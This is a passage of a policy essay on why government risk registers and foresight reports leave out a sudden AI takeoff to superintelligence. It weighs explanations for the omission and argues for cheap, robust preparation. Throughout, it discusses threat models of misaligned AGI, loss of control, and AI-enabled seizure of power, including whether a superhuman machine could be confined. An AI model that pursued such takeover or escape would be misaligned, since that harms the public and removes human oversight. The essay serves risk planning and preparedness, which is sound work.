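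The 2026 register came out that July. In its guide to the new edition, the Cabinet Office still classes AI as a chronic risk and mainly discusses how it makes cyber-attacks faster and easier. The new risks described in the guide include attacks on data infrastructure, interference in democracy and disruption to the criminal justice system, but not loss of control. The classified assessment behind the register could contain more, because the Cabinet Office keeps some sensitive areas out of the public version.

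Departments must now show how chronic risks, including AI, could make their acute risks worse. This could bring parts of a takeoff into the register indirectly. The owner of the water risk might raise the likelihood of a cyber-attack on treatment plants, and the owner of the power risk might do the same for the grid. But each owner would see only a small change in one entry, and unless somebody looked at the entries together, nobody would see that a single cause could trigger them all in the same month.

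### An American assessment with almost no ceiling

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 puts the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, in charge of a joint assessment of the catastrophic and existential risks the world faces over the next 30 years. PolicyRisk, a website that publishes US law with summaries, lists the many bodies that must take part, including NASA and the Treasury.

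*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), produced by a RAND research centre, covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Its categories for deaths range from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more". A disaster could kill a thousand times the UK's threshold for a top score and still fall into RAND's lowest category.

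Willis and colleagues estimate that a volcanic supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years and a very large asteroid impact about once in 10 million. They give no figure for an AI catastrophe and call its likelihood "deeply uncertain". They argue that the evidence is too thin to support a confident estimate, and that a single number would hide the differences between a volcano, whose history geologists can study, and a technology with no comparable record. They ask how each catastrophe could unfold, what it would do and where people could intervene. They also point out that low confidence in an estimate does not mean low probability, but an assessor who scores an unknown likelihood as 1 records it as low.

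This approach includes extreme AI risk. A chart in the assessment shows misaligned AGI separately from AI's effects on existing risks. The suggested measures include pausing AI development until safety protocols exist and making it possible to modify or roll back AI systems that cause harm.

Under response and recovery, however, the entry for AI is "not applicable", because the possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. For nuclear war, Willis and colleagues still suggest stockpiles of food and medicine and arrangements to keep the government running, even though estimates of its chance this century run from negligible to over 80%. Uncertainty about likelihood therefore can't be the whole reason for the AI entry. The difference is that nobody can describe what a misaligned superintelligence would do to a country, whereas people know fairly well what a nuclear weapon does to a city.

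That is a fair point about how little is known, but it is a weak reason to leave the box empty. A government can work out who would have the authority to shut down a data centre, or how ministers would communicate if they no longer trusted their networks, without knowing exactly how the AI would behave. Willis and colleagues recommend that countries write plans once adequate evidence supports the risk assessments, but also that they adapt their planning to uncertainties that research can't resolve. The second recommendation is more useful for a sudden takeoff, because adequate evidence might arrive only after the takeoff had begun.

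### Why governments keep scoring

The main argument for scores is that governments have to choose between risks. The Cabinet Office argues that standard scales let people compare different threats and decide what to do first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 31000, an international risk management standard that advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and match their efforts to the expected harm. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* has no scores and gives AI and foodborne disease entries in the same format, so a minister with money for only one of them would learn little about which should come first.

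Scores also make officials accountable, because outsiders can see when a score changes and ask why. In the 2025 register, the failure of water infrastructure had an impact score of 1, the lowest. In 2026 it had a 5, the highest, because further analysis had found much larger effects on essential services. Such a large change in one year casts doubt on the first score, but a wrong number in public is easier to challenge than a vague paragraph.

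The same argument applies to a takeoff. If the register gave it a likelihood of 1, AI researchers could dispute the score, and the Cabinet Office would have to defend it and could raise it in a later edition. People who worry about a takeoff sometimes distrust scoring, and on a capped scale they have good reason to, but they would probably gain more from a bad score than from none.

### Published repairs

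The simplest fix is to let analysts overrule the ranking, as Policy Horizons Canada did for its eight underanticipated disruptions, which include world war. Scoring is useful because it lets analysts compare scenarios on the same basis. Overrides make that comparison less consistent, so analysts should explain each one. Policy Horizons gave general reasons why people underrate disruptions but did not explain each of its eight choices.

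Another fix is to show uncertainty next to the score. The UK register gives each score a confidence rating, and lines around the point on a risk's own chart show the plausible range of its scores. On the main matrix, though, the government groups some of the most sensitive risks and plots only each group's average. This hides the position of any extreme risk in the group, much like the minority view in the Canadian example.

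In a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 AI risks over the next five years. For the risks in their own field, the experts assigned a probability to each of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. If governments and organisations add no new safeguards, false information and dangerous AI capabilities have nearly the same mean severity, at 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. But the experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm and dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, so the gap could be smaller, but a ranking by mean severity would not show it.

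Even on this scale, the top level, "catastrophic", starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so it includes both a very expensive cyber-attack and human extinction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The probability estimates depend heavily on where the top level starts. They cite forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, where estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. The forecasters were different people, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

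The published curves also average the experts' probabilities, so they can hide a split in the panel, as a Delphi median can. But Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone can check which averages hide one.

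## Institutional and psychological reasons for the omission

Some teams left out a sudden takeoff even though their method allowed for one, so people look for institutional and psychological explanations. Most of these explanations involve pressures that are fairly easy to document, but it is much harder to show that the pressures made anyone drop the scenario.

### They may have thought it too unlikely

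The simplest and best-documented explanation is that the authors considered a sudden takeoff and reasonably judged it too improbable within the period they covered. The Government Office for Science stated in print that an intelligence explosion was possible but not likely by 2030.

That judgement was defensible at the time. In the survey that Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023, AI researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. They also gave a median estimate of 20% for dramatically faster technological progress within two years of that point. Multiplying the two gives about 2% by 2029, a rough figure because it combines two separate summaries of the answers. Though low, a 2% probability would score 3 out of 5 for likelihood on the UK register's scale, which is too high to ignore.

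The office's later change of mind fits this explanation too. In 2026 it covered the scenario fully, after two years of much stronger evidence, although it was under broadly the same institutional pressures as in 2024. The subject may also have become more respectable in those two years, so this isn't conclusive.

The explanation fits the Canadian reports less well. Policy Horizons Canada kept world war and an American civil war on its 2024 list and thought survey respondents had underrated both, so it was willing to include disruptions that many people found improbable. Its AI scenarios, two of which include mock documents dated 2035, came out in February 2026. That month, the OECD paper concluded that the evidence couldn't rule out superintelligence even by 2030.

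### Pressures inside government

Officials may fear looking unserious, and in 2020 they had some reason to. Montgomery and Nelson wrote that year that AI scenarios required so many leaps of faith that listing their errors had become "a satirical pastime". But the idea that this fear kept a takeoff out of any particular report is conjecture. Policy Horizons Canada doesn't seem easily embarrassed. According to the Western Standard, a Canadian news site, the office thought it plausible in one report that by 2040 poor Canadians would hunt, fish and forage on public land without regard for the rules. Officials may find it more respectable to write about poverty than about superintelligence.

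An executive order of September 2026 requires US federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in their reports, websites and job titles, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office and kept its existing programmes. The order may remove the embarrassment of using the term, but it also makes the term apply to any AI. A future US report could use it on every page without describing anything more capable than a person, so a word search will no longer show whether US agencies have considered the scenario.

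Another explanation is that no department owns the risk. A takeoff would affect defence, energy, employment and science, and each ministry could reasonably expect another to deal with it. This explanation is well supported for risk registers. Every risk in the UK system belongs to a department or other public body, so a risk without an owner has no obvious way onto the register. Britain's science department keeps loss of control in its own register, but even for that risk it named no mechanism for coordinating preparation across government.

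No ministry is clearly responsible for a sudden takeoff to superintelligence, but that does less to explain why foresight reports omit it, because a foresight office can describe a disruption without finding anyone to handle it. Policy Horizons Canada leaves readers to work out who should prepare for each of its 35 disruptions. One of them, "Billionaires run the world", doesn't clearly belong to any ministry either.

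Clients also want scenarios they can act on, preferably soon, and this preference is documented at least in the United States. Most US policy and intelligence agencies concentrate on near-term threats because elected officials often care little about what happens after the next election, according to World Politics Review's *The National Intelligence Council Paints a Grim Future of ‘Disruption’* (2017). *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies* adds that daily operations often displace planning, and that contingency planning replaces scenario planning.

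CFG dropped one combination of factors partly because another seemed more relevant to policymakers, a documented example of how the preference can shape a set of scenarios. No similar record exists of a takeoff scenario being dropped because a client found it unusable. Foresight offices also publish scenarios that their clients can do little about. For example, a Canadian minister could prepare for a civil war in the United States but would struggle to prevent one.

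Foresight teams can write a takeoff scenario without inside information from AI companies, though they need it to estimate when a takeoff might begin or how likely it is. CFG wrote a full intelligence-explosion scenario even though none of the experts who sent it written comments came directly from industry. The companies' control of the best evidence is well documented, most recently in Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment, but this secrecy probably matters more indirectly, by making progress look slower from outside and a takeoff easier to dismiss as improbable.

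### The closure of the US futures unit

A foresight office can also lose its political support, as the US National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group did. The council provides long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies and had published *Global Trends*, the best-known American foresight report, since the late 1990s. The group produced a new edition every four years. The last to appear was *Global Trends* (2021), and the next was due in 2025.

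The group was closed, as reported. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced its elimination as part of a reorganisation of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI's *Fact Sheet* accuses the group of neglecting its purpose and serving a partisan agenda. It says Gabbard's team reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition, found that it broke professional standards of analysis, and concluded that its agenda ran counter to all of the president's national security priorities. Gabbard scrapped both the edition and the team, as SAN's *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reports.

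Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, denied that *Global Trends* had ever pursued a political agenda. Former officials told The New York Times that its warnings about climate change had become an obstacle to the Trump administration's support for fossil fuels. Outsiders don't have the draft, so they can't check either side's account of it. Neither side suggested that AI was the problem.

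Political disfavour can push a subject out of official reports, as happened with climate change. Sikorsky (2026) writes in *US Intelligence Community’s 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change* that the intelligence agencies left it out of their annual threat assessment in 2025, for the first time in over a decade, and again in 2026. AI still has a section in ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), but that document deals mainly with threats during the next year, so it is a poor substitute for a report that looked decades ahead. ODNI also told its research agency to invest in near-term problems rather than long-term concepts that might never become relevant.

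The Pentagon had a smaller unit of this kind, the Office of Net Assessment, with about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million. The think tank CNAS (2025) credited it with crucial and often contrarian analysis. *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office dissolved in March 2025, intending to rebuild it. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that people elsewhere in the intelligence agencies are learning from firings and revoked security clearances to keep quiet.

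Governments have closed foresight units whose work they disliked, and this is documented, but the idea that it has kept a takeoff out of any report remains conjecture. The American closures can't explain a Canadian list from the year before. Bleak reports also don't always bring punishment. The Western Standard reported that Policy Horizons Canada's budget rose by 6% to $3.8 million despite its record of grim predictions.

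The closures may matter more for the future. The loss could be modest, since *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies* found that *Global Trends* had little direct effect on policy, but reversing it would take time. As SAN notes, staff spend months on each edition under one administration and traditionally publish it early in the next, so an edition for early 2029 would need a new team at work in 2028. The current director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has also taken over the White House's AI portfolio, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. He now leads American AI policy while running an office that has closed its own long-range forecasting unit.

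### What people find hard to imagine

Psychologists have repeatedly shown that people underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria gave participants series of numbers, such as a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years, and asked them to estimate a later value by intuition. Each number is about 2.7 times the last, so after five more years the index would reach roughly 22,000. It was not unusual for two thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help.

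A similar mistake about AI would produce a large underestimate. If the length of tasks that AI can finish doubles every seven months, it grows about 380-fold in five years. Someone who assumes that every seven months adds only as much as the first seven will expect about tenfold growth.

This experiment is most relevant to people who answer by feel, such as the 500 respondents to the Canadian survey. It is much less relevant to teams that calculate their curves, as the OECD team did. It also explains only part of the omission, because a person who extrapolates an exponential trend perfectly will still miss a takeoff in which the growth rate itself rises.

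People also judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine it. Policy Horizons Canada gave this as one reason people underrate high-impact disruptions. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues found evidence for this tendency in an experiment on an invented disease (*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, 1985). They gave students a description of symptoms that were either easy to picture, such as headaches, or hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who tried to imagine having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them. Trying to imagine the hard symptoms had the opposite effect.

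If this carries over to AI, asking officials to picture superintelligence without giving them concrete details could leave them more sceptical than before. Such details would make it easier to imagine, though Montgomery and Nelson warn that they can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is. They also describe a related error, in which people round very small probabilities down to zero. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies had warnings that somebody might use aircraft as weapons but didn't act on them because they found the plot highly unlikely. Officials could easily dismiss a 2% estimate for a takeoff in the same way.

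The idea that planners dismiss a takeoff because it resembles science fiction is plausible, but it has weaker support and remains conjecture. The resemblance could also make planners more likely to consider a takeoff. Montgomery and Nelson think science fiction already has a significant influence on policy by supplying metaphors and drawing attention to particular threats. A researcher could test the idea inexpensively by giving two randomly chosen groups of officials the same takeoff scenario, mentioning a well-known film to only one group, and comparing how plausible each group finds the scenario.

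### Whether anyone can see past superintelligence

Vinge's 1993 paper offers a more principled reason to end scenarios early. If people can't think as well as a superintelligence, they can't predict what it would do, so they can't foresee the world it would create. Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". A planner who accepts this argument may decide to end every scenario just before superintelligence arrives.

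The RAND assessment of catastrophic risks is the closest to a documented case of such reasoning. Willis and colleagues left the response to an AI catastrophe blank, saying its pathways were too uncertain. However, they didn't cite Vinge, and they did suggest measures for the years before such a catastrophe.

The claim that a superintelligence's behavior can't be predicted is partly right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, often uses the example of a chess player who faces a much stronger opponent. The weaker player can't predict the opponent's moves, since anyone who could would play just as well, but can still predict who will win. That prediction depends on knowing that the opponent wants to win. Nobody can be sure what a superintelligence would want, so even the outcome is uncertain.

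Planners are limited in what they can say about the time after a takeoff, but most of the decisions they could prepare for come earlier. Before it begins, they can describe which companies are automating their research, what those companies must tell the government and who could order a pause. During the transition, the AI would still run on chips in known buildings, the newest models might take months to train, and ministers, courts and power grids would still exist. Planners can describe the week in which a company tells the government that AI now does nearly all of its research, even if they cannot describe the world two years later.

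Vinge described part of this period. He expected automation to take over more and more senior jobs as the change approached, and he discussed whether people could confine a superhuman machine. CFG and the AI Futures Project have since written takeoff scenarios that proceed year by year or month by month. The details may well be wrong, but a ministry can still use these scenarios to find out which decisions it isn't ready to make.

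### Evidence that would separate the explanations

All these explanations predict the same published report, one that omits a sudden takeoff, but they differ on how the authors came to leave it out.

| Explanation | What early drafts would contain | What the authors would say in interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Judged too unlikely | The scenario, with an estimate or argument against it | Their private estimates were low |
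| Fear of looking unserious | The scenario, cut or toned down without an argument | Their private estimates were higher than the report suggests |
| No owner, or no use to clients | The scenario, with a note that no department could act on it | They thought it possible but couldn't find an audience |
| Political disfavour | The scenario, removed after review by senior officials | Somebody told them to drop it, or they expected to be told |
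| Hard to imagine | No trace of the scenario | It didn't occur to them, or they couldn't describe it |
| Nothing can be foreseen | A scenario that stops at human-level AI | They saw no point in going further |

Several of these reasons could apply to the same report. Workshop procedures that favour agreement could also have removed the scenario. If so, the drafts would show a minority arguing for it.

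Drafts are better evidence than interviews because few foresight professionals will want to remember, after the AI progress of 2026, that they never considered superintelligence, while hindsight can't change a long list written in 2023. For the Canadian report, the most useful draft would be any longer list the office had before it settled on 35 disruptions. Researchers could also compare the improbable disruptions that a team kept with the ones it dropped. If the team kept others that it thought were as unlikely and as harmful as a takeoff, low probability can't explain why it dropped the takeoff.

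In the American case, the draft that Gabbard's team rejected would show whether the Strategic Futures Group had written about a takeoff. If it hadn't, closing the group removed a place where the scenario might later have appeared, but did not cause its omission from that draft.

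## Arguments for planning for a sudden takeoff

Three arguments support planning for a sudden takeoff even if it is unlikely. The first is based on how long preparations take, the second on how planners should choose when they can't agree on probabilities, and the third on how often past technologies have jumped ahead of their trends.

### Stakes and lead time

The argument from lead time has two premises and a conclusion:

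1. A sudden takeoff could do very large or irreversible harm.
2. Some preparations that would reduce the harm take longer than the takeoff itself.
3. Governments therefore have to start those preparations before they know that a takeoff is coming.

To support the first premise, Forethought imagines the technological progress of the century after 1925 happening in ten years, while people think no faster than before. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Some bad decisions would also be permanent. If a small group used AI to seize control of a country, it would probably also control the more capable AI that came later, so nobody else could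 use that AI to restore the balance of power.

Sceptics can accept all this and still argue that alignment research is the only preparation worth doing now. If superintelligence is misaligned, they reason, it will take over and nothing else will matter. If it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems better than people could.

Forethought agrees that some work can wait. For example, there is little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find much faster. But it identifies several kinds of problem that people can't leave to later AI:

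- **Problems that arrive early.** AI may be able to help somebody seize power before it can help a government prevent this.
- **Windows that close.** Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons and may soon agree new rules for outer space. The last major space agreement has lasted nearly 60 years.
- **Slow human processes.** Treaties take years to negotiate, and ministers need time to learn a subject. Superintelligence would not necessarily speed these up much.
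- **Deals that depend on ignorance.** The United States and China might each promise to share power while neither knows who will be ahead. A guaranteed 20% of the benefits may be worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of them. Once one country has won, it has no reason to sign.

The argument about slow human processes is the most convincing, because it doesn't depend on any theory of how AI will develop. The argument about deals is weaker, since a winner with superintelligence might break its promise.

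Governments might not be able to improvise an adequate response once a takeoff began. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists 65 things a government might have to do in an AI crisis, such as containing a system already in use, and sets out 28 scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats or cyber-attacks. It rates 13 capabilities on whether a competent government could manage them in time without specific preparation, and concludes that all but one would generally need it. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a government lacking just one of those 12 might still fail.

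This is weak evidence, because the researchers assigned the ratings themselves, with at most two for each capability, and they call the results illustrative. They also judged that governments could improvise several of the responses to biological and cyber threats. They cite a Chatham House finding that governments built their response networks during, rather than before, the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyber-attack and the Covid-19 pandemic. That suggests governments can improvise, but they had more than a year to do it in both the financial crisis and the pandemic.

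Preparations that take longer than the takeoff must start before it begins. If a treaty takes 36 months and the takeoff lasts 12, negotiators must start at least 24 months before the takeoff begins to have the treaty in force by the end of it, and 30 months before to have it in force by the halfway point. A warning that arrives on the first day of the takeoff helps only with preparations that take less than a year.

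A government could agree on a trigger now and act only when AI crosses it, but it would still need just as long to prepare. AI companies already make "if-then commitments" of this kind, in which a dangerous capability sets off a specific safety measure. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a state must know who will act, and with what authority and expertise, well before AI crosses the threshold. With a trigger, a government could do only the slow work early, for example by drafting an emergency law that parliament would pass later.

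Early preparations may also be for the wrong crisis. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a disease like Covid-19, which people could spread without symptoms. Lead time is therefore a better argument for building general abilities early than for writing a detailed plan around one imagined takeoff.

### Tiny probabilities of huge losses

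Sarma and colleagues warn that the argument that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much can, taken to extremes, justify almost any spending on precautions. Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. In the thought experiment, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you trust the stranger, some promised reward is large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. A risk score with no upper limit can be exploited in the same way.

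The way to test whether planning for a takeoff relies on this trick is to ask how large the loss has to be. A programme is worth its cost, on average, if:

p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance that a takeoff happens and does serious harm, r is the share of the harm that the programme would prevent, L is the loss without it, and C is its cost. Suppose the programme costs £100 million and would prevent 10% of the harm. Both numbers are invented, though £100 million is small by government standards.

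| Chance of the harm | Smallest loss that justifies the programme |
|---|---|
| 10% | £10 billion |
| 2% | £50 billion |
| 0.1% | £1 trillion |
| One in a million | £1,000 trillion |

The case for a programme at this cost stops depending on extreme stakes once the probability is around 2%. A loss of £50 billion is then enough to justify it, and the UK's risk register already has a score for losses of that size. If the probability were one in a million, the loss would have to exceed three centuries of Britain's current economic output, and the argument would resemble Pascal's mugging.

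Plausible estimates are near or above that level. At the 6% from the earlier risk-register example, a loss of £17 billion would justify the programme. The 2023 survey of AI researchers implied only about a 2% chance of dramatically faster technological progress by 2029. If such progress had a 30% chance of ending badly, p would be 0.6% and the loss would have to be about £170 billion, which is severe but only about 6% of a year's output. Forethought estimates a roughly even chance that AI-driven software research would produce accelerating progress, though that is only one step towards a harmful takeoff.

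By the same formula, the argument is weaker for programmes that cost more or prevent less harm. A £10 billion programme with the same effect would justify its cost at a 2% chance only if the loss were at least £5 trillion, and the argument would again depend on extreme stakes. A programme that prevented 1% of the harm instead of 10% would need a loss ten times as large. So the stakes make a strong case for cheap preparations, but anyone who proposes expensive ones has to show that a harmful takeoff is fairly likely or that the preparations would work well.

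Governments can also set a minimum probability so that they don't plan for extremely unlikely disasters, however severe. According to Mengesha and colleagues, British assessors exclude emerging risks that they expect less often than once in 100,000 years. A 0.1% annual chance of a harmful takeoff would be a hundred times that minimum.

### Robustness under deep uncertainty

Good forecasts would settle much of this argument about p, but AI forecasts have a poor record. Sarma and colleagues report that experts' median estimate of when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. They also cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

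Under deep uncertainty, people can't agree on the probabilities of different futures or on a model for estimating them. The robustness argument holds that a plan should then perform acceptably across many futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. A team can only find out whether a plan does this by testing it against those futures, including the extreme ones.

The best-known version of this approach comes from RAND, where analysts argued in the early 1980s about computer simulations of combat. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, recalls that in 1982, while a British fleet spent two months sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the simulations' supporters to predict the war. The supporters declined, saying their models offered insight, not predictions. Lempert thinks the sceptics should instead have asked whether the models could have helped the British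 decide which forces to send.

In robust decision making, officials start with some candidate policies instead of following the normal practice of agreeing on what is likely and then choosing the best policy for it. They simulate each candidate in a large number of futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. Then they revise the policy, often by adding signposts and fallback measures, and test it again. One early study simulated four combinations of carbon taxes and technology subsidies in 1,611 futures, and using both together was the robust choice.

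A common way to compare policies is by regret, the gap between a policy's result in a given future and the best result any available policy could have achieved there. The table below shows invented scores, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | AI stalls | Steady progress | Sudden takeoff | Largest regret | Largest regret without the takeoff column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote AI adoption | 10 (0) | 20 (0) | −100 (40) | 40 | 0 |
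| Promote adoption and prepare for a takeoff | 8 (2) | 17 (3) | −60 (0) | 3 | 3 |

A government that wants to minimise its largest possible regret will prepare, because it then risks losing only 3 points instead of 40. If the takeoff column is missing, the same rule favours adoption alone, which does better in every remaining future. Preparing then looks like a waste however the team weighs those futures, and testing another thousand futures between a stall and steady progress wouldn't reveal the problem.

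The scenarios that Canadian officials and researchers discussed in 2025 show something similar with real policies. *AI National Security Scenarios* suggests responding to a stall by promoting adoption and strengthening cyber defences. For every scenario with superintelligence, it suggests international cooperation, whether to avoid war, to stop one actor from dominating the world, or to prevent anyone from building a system that nobody can control. A team that considered only the stall would have had much less reason to pursue such cooperation.

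The regret rule is weak because it ignores probability. It would favour preparing even if a takeoff had a one-in-a-billion chance, which is the problem in Pascal's mugging. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview, lists choosing a plan that minimises regret, instead of one that maximises impact, as a mistake. It also lists treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual, so this criticism doesn't justify leaving a takeoff out.

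Planners can deal with the problem by working out how likely a takeoff would have to be to change their decision. In the example, preparing gains 40 points in a takeoff, but loses 2 in a stall and 3 under steady progress. Preparing is better on average if the chance of a takeoff is above about 5% when the alternative is a stall, or 7% when it is steady progress. Officials don't have to agree whether the chance is 15% or 60%, since both lead to the same decision. Their disagreement would affect the decision if half of them thought the chance was below 5%.

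Another common approach is to count the futures in which a policy's regret stays below some limit. With a limit of 5 points, the policy that includes preparation passes in all three futures and adoption alone passes in two. But if steady progress is split into ten slightly different futures, adoption alone passes in 11 of 12 and looks quite safe. Counting gives each future equal weight, so the choice of scenarios implicitly sets their probabilities.

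Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a list of emergency capabilities in the United States involved terrorism, which skewed the list towards terrorist threats. Adding a sudden takeoff to a set of scenarios could skew it too, especially if enthusiasts add several versions. To make their choice of scenarios visible, Mengesha and colleagues set three yes-or-no questions in advance for each type of crisis and look for a scenario for each of the eight combinations of answers. For loss of control, one question is whether AI has repeatedly improved itself. Their scenarios still fit the British government's Take-Off world better than its Slow Burn world, so they lean towards fast progress.

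A set of scenarios can't include every extreme future. It is reasonable to include one if there is evidence that it could happen and if it would change which policy planners choose. Research on AI that improves AI provides evidence that a sudden takeoff could happen. Considering a sudden takeoff would change the choice whenever a policy that works in slower futures would fail in a fast one.

Some American strategists already reason this way. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in *Import AI 473* a RAND strategy called Freedom of Action, which would have the United States spend money now to keep its options open. The strategy depends on five uncertainties, including how close the danger is and whether countries can cooperate to restrain AI. The closer the danger, the stronger the case for policies that buy time over faster development. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI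 Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Both strategies would cost money, and Clark's main conclusion from the Freedom of Action paper is that keeping options open would cost a lot.

### How often technologies have jumped

The argument from base rates is that technology has sometimes improved suddenly, so planners can't rule out a sudden change in AI merely because past progress looks smooth. They may dismiss a takeoff because they assume that technology always improves gradually.

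The most systematic evidence is a historical study, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). It measures each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend a result appeared. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and longer ones as large.

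| Event | Measure | Change | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | From over a week by ship to hours | 2,085 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About four times as fast as the fastest liner | 351 years |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight, compared with TNT | From about 2 to about 4,500 | About 7,000 years |
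| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | From hours to minutes | About 500 years |

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one jump of ten or more years' progress in 20 of them, and a jump of at least a century's progress in 15. Many of the trends were patchy, so the researchers also judged which jumps clearly broke with the past. Ten events produced clear jumps of more than a century's progress, affecting 12 of the 38 trends.

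These counts overstate how often technologies jump, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain a jump. Even so, large, clear jumps averaged only about one per trend per thousand years, which implies about a 2% chance that a given trend will have one within two decades. This record shows that technologies sometimes jump, but it gives little reason to expect a jump by default.

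For a smooth but very fast takeoff, changes in the rate of progress are more informative than jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found relatively sharp changes of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, after a discovery in 1987, the highest temperature at which any known material could conduct electricity without resistance began to rise by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4. Grace calls the link between jumps and changes of pace a quick observation that somebody should check.

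The most damaging objection is that these jumps were in single measures, not in whole societies, and the study's data support it. Sixteen of the 38 trends measured one feature of a product, such as a ship's size, and these had 73 of the 88 jumps AI Impacts found. The six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its main job had only two jumps, neither large. The telegraph of 1858 was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship several times heavier than any before it, lost money for years. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, showed a jump of even ten years.

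Superintelligence would require AI to improve at nearly everything, so progress toward it resembles progress on the broad measures more than on the narrow ones. The study contains no example of an entire society making a century of progress in two years. The industrial revolution, the usual example of a whole economy changing pace, took generations.

A sudden jump in a single measure can matter a great deal. The first intercontinental missile cut the minimum time a weapon needed to travel between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Governments had to rebuild their defences around the shorter time, though most of the economy carried on as before. A jump in AI's ability to do AI research would also be a jump in one measure, but it could speed up progress in many others.

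The first transatlantic flight, in 1919, suggests how a sudden takeoff might happen. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for sixteen years, but they had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles, when the crossing time suddenly fell. This would have surprised anyone who watched only ships, but someone who also tracked the range of aeroplanes could have seen it coming. AI research could have a similar threshold, at the point where AI no longer needs people for any essential step.

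### Including the scenario without predicting it

All three arguments would support planning for a takeoff even if its probability were well below one half. The lead-time argument justifies cheap preparations even at a probability of a few per cent, and a higher probability strengthens it. The regret table doesn't use probabilities. The historical record, taken alone, would make a takeoff look unusual. Accepting all three arguments therefore gives a planner no reason to call a takeoff the most likely future. That claim would need direct evidence that AI can keep speeding up its own development, and that evidence remains divided.

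The regret table also shows the risk of making a takeoff the central forecast. Suppose a third policy assumed a takeoff would happen and halted most ordinary uses of AI. It might score −55 in a takeoff, slightly better than the other two policies, but −15 if AI stalled and −10 under steady progress. Its largest regret would be 30. The largest regret for the policy that promotes adoption and also prepares would rise only from 3 to 5, so that policy would still be the safest choice.

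Governments already plan for other dangers without expecting them to happen. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasts with planning for a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, either of which needs comprehensive plans even if officials think it unlikely. A defence ministry can plan for a war over Taiwan without predicting one, and it must still fund its other work.

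## Arguments against planning for a sudden takeoff

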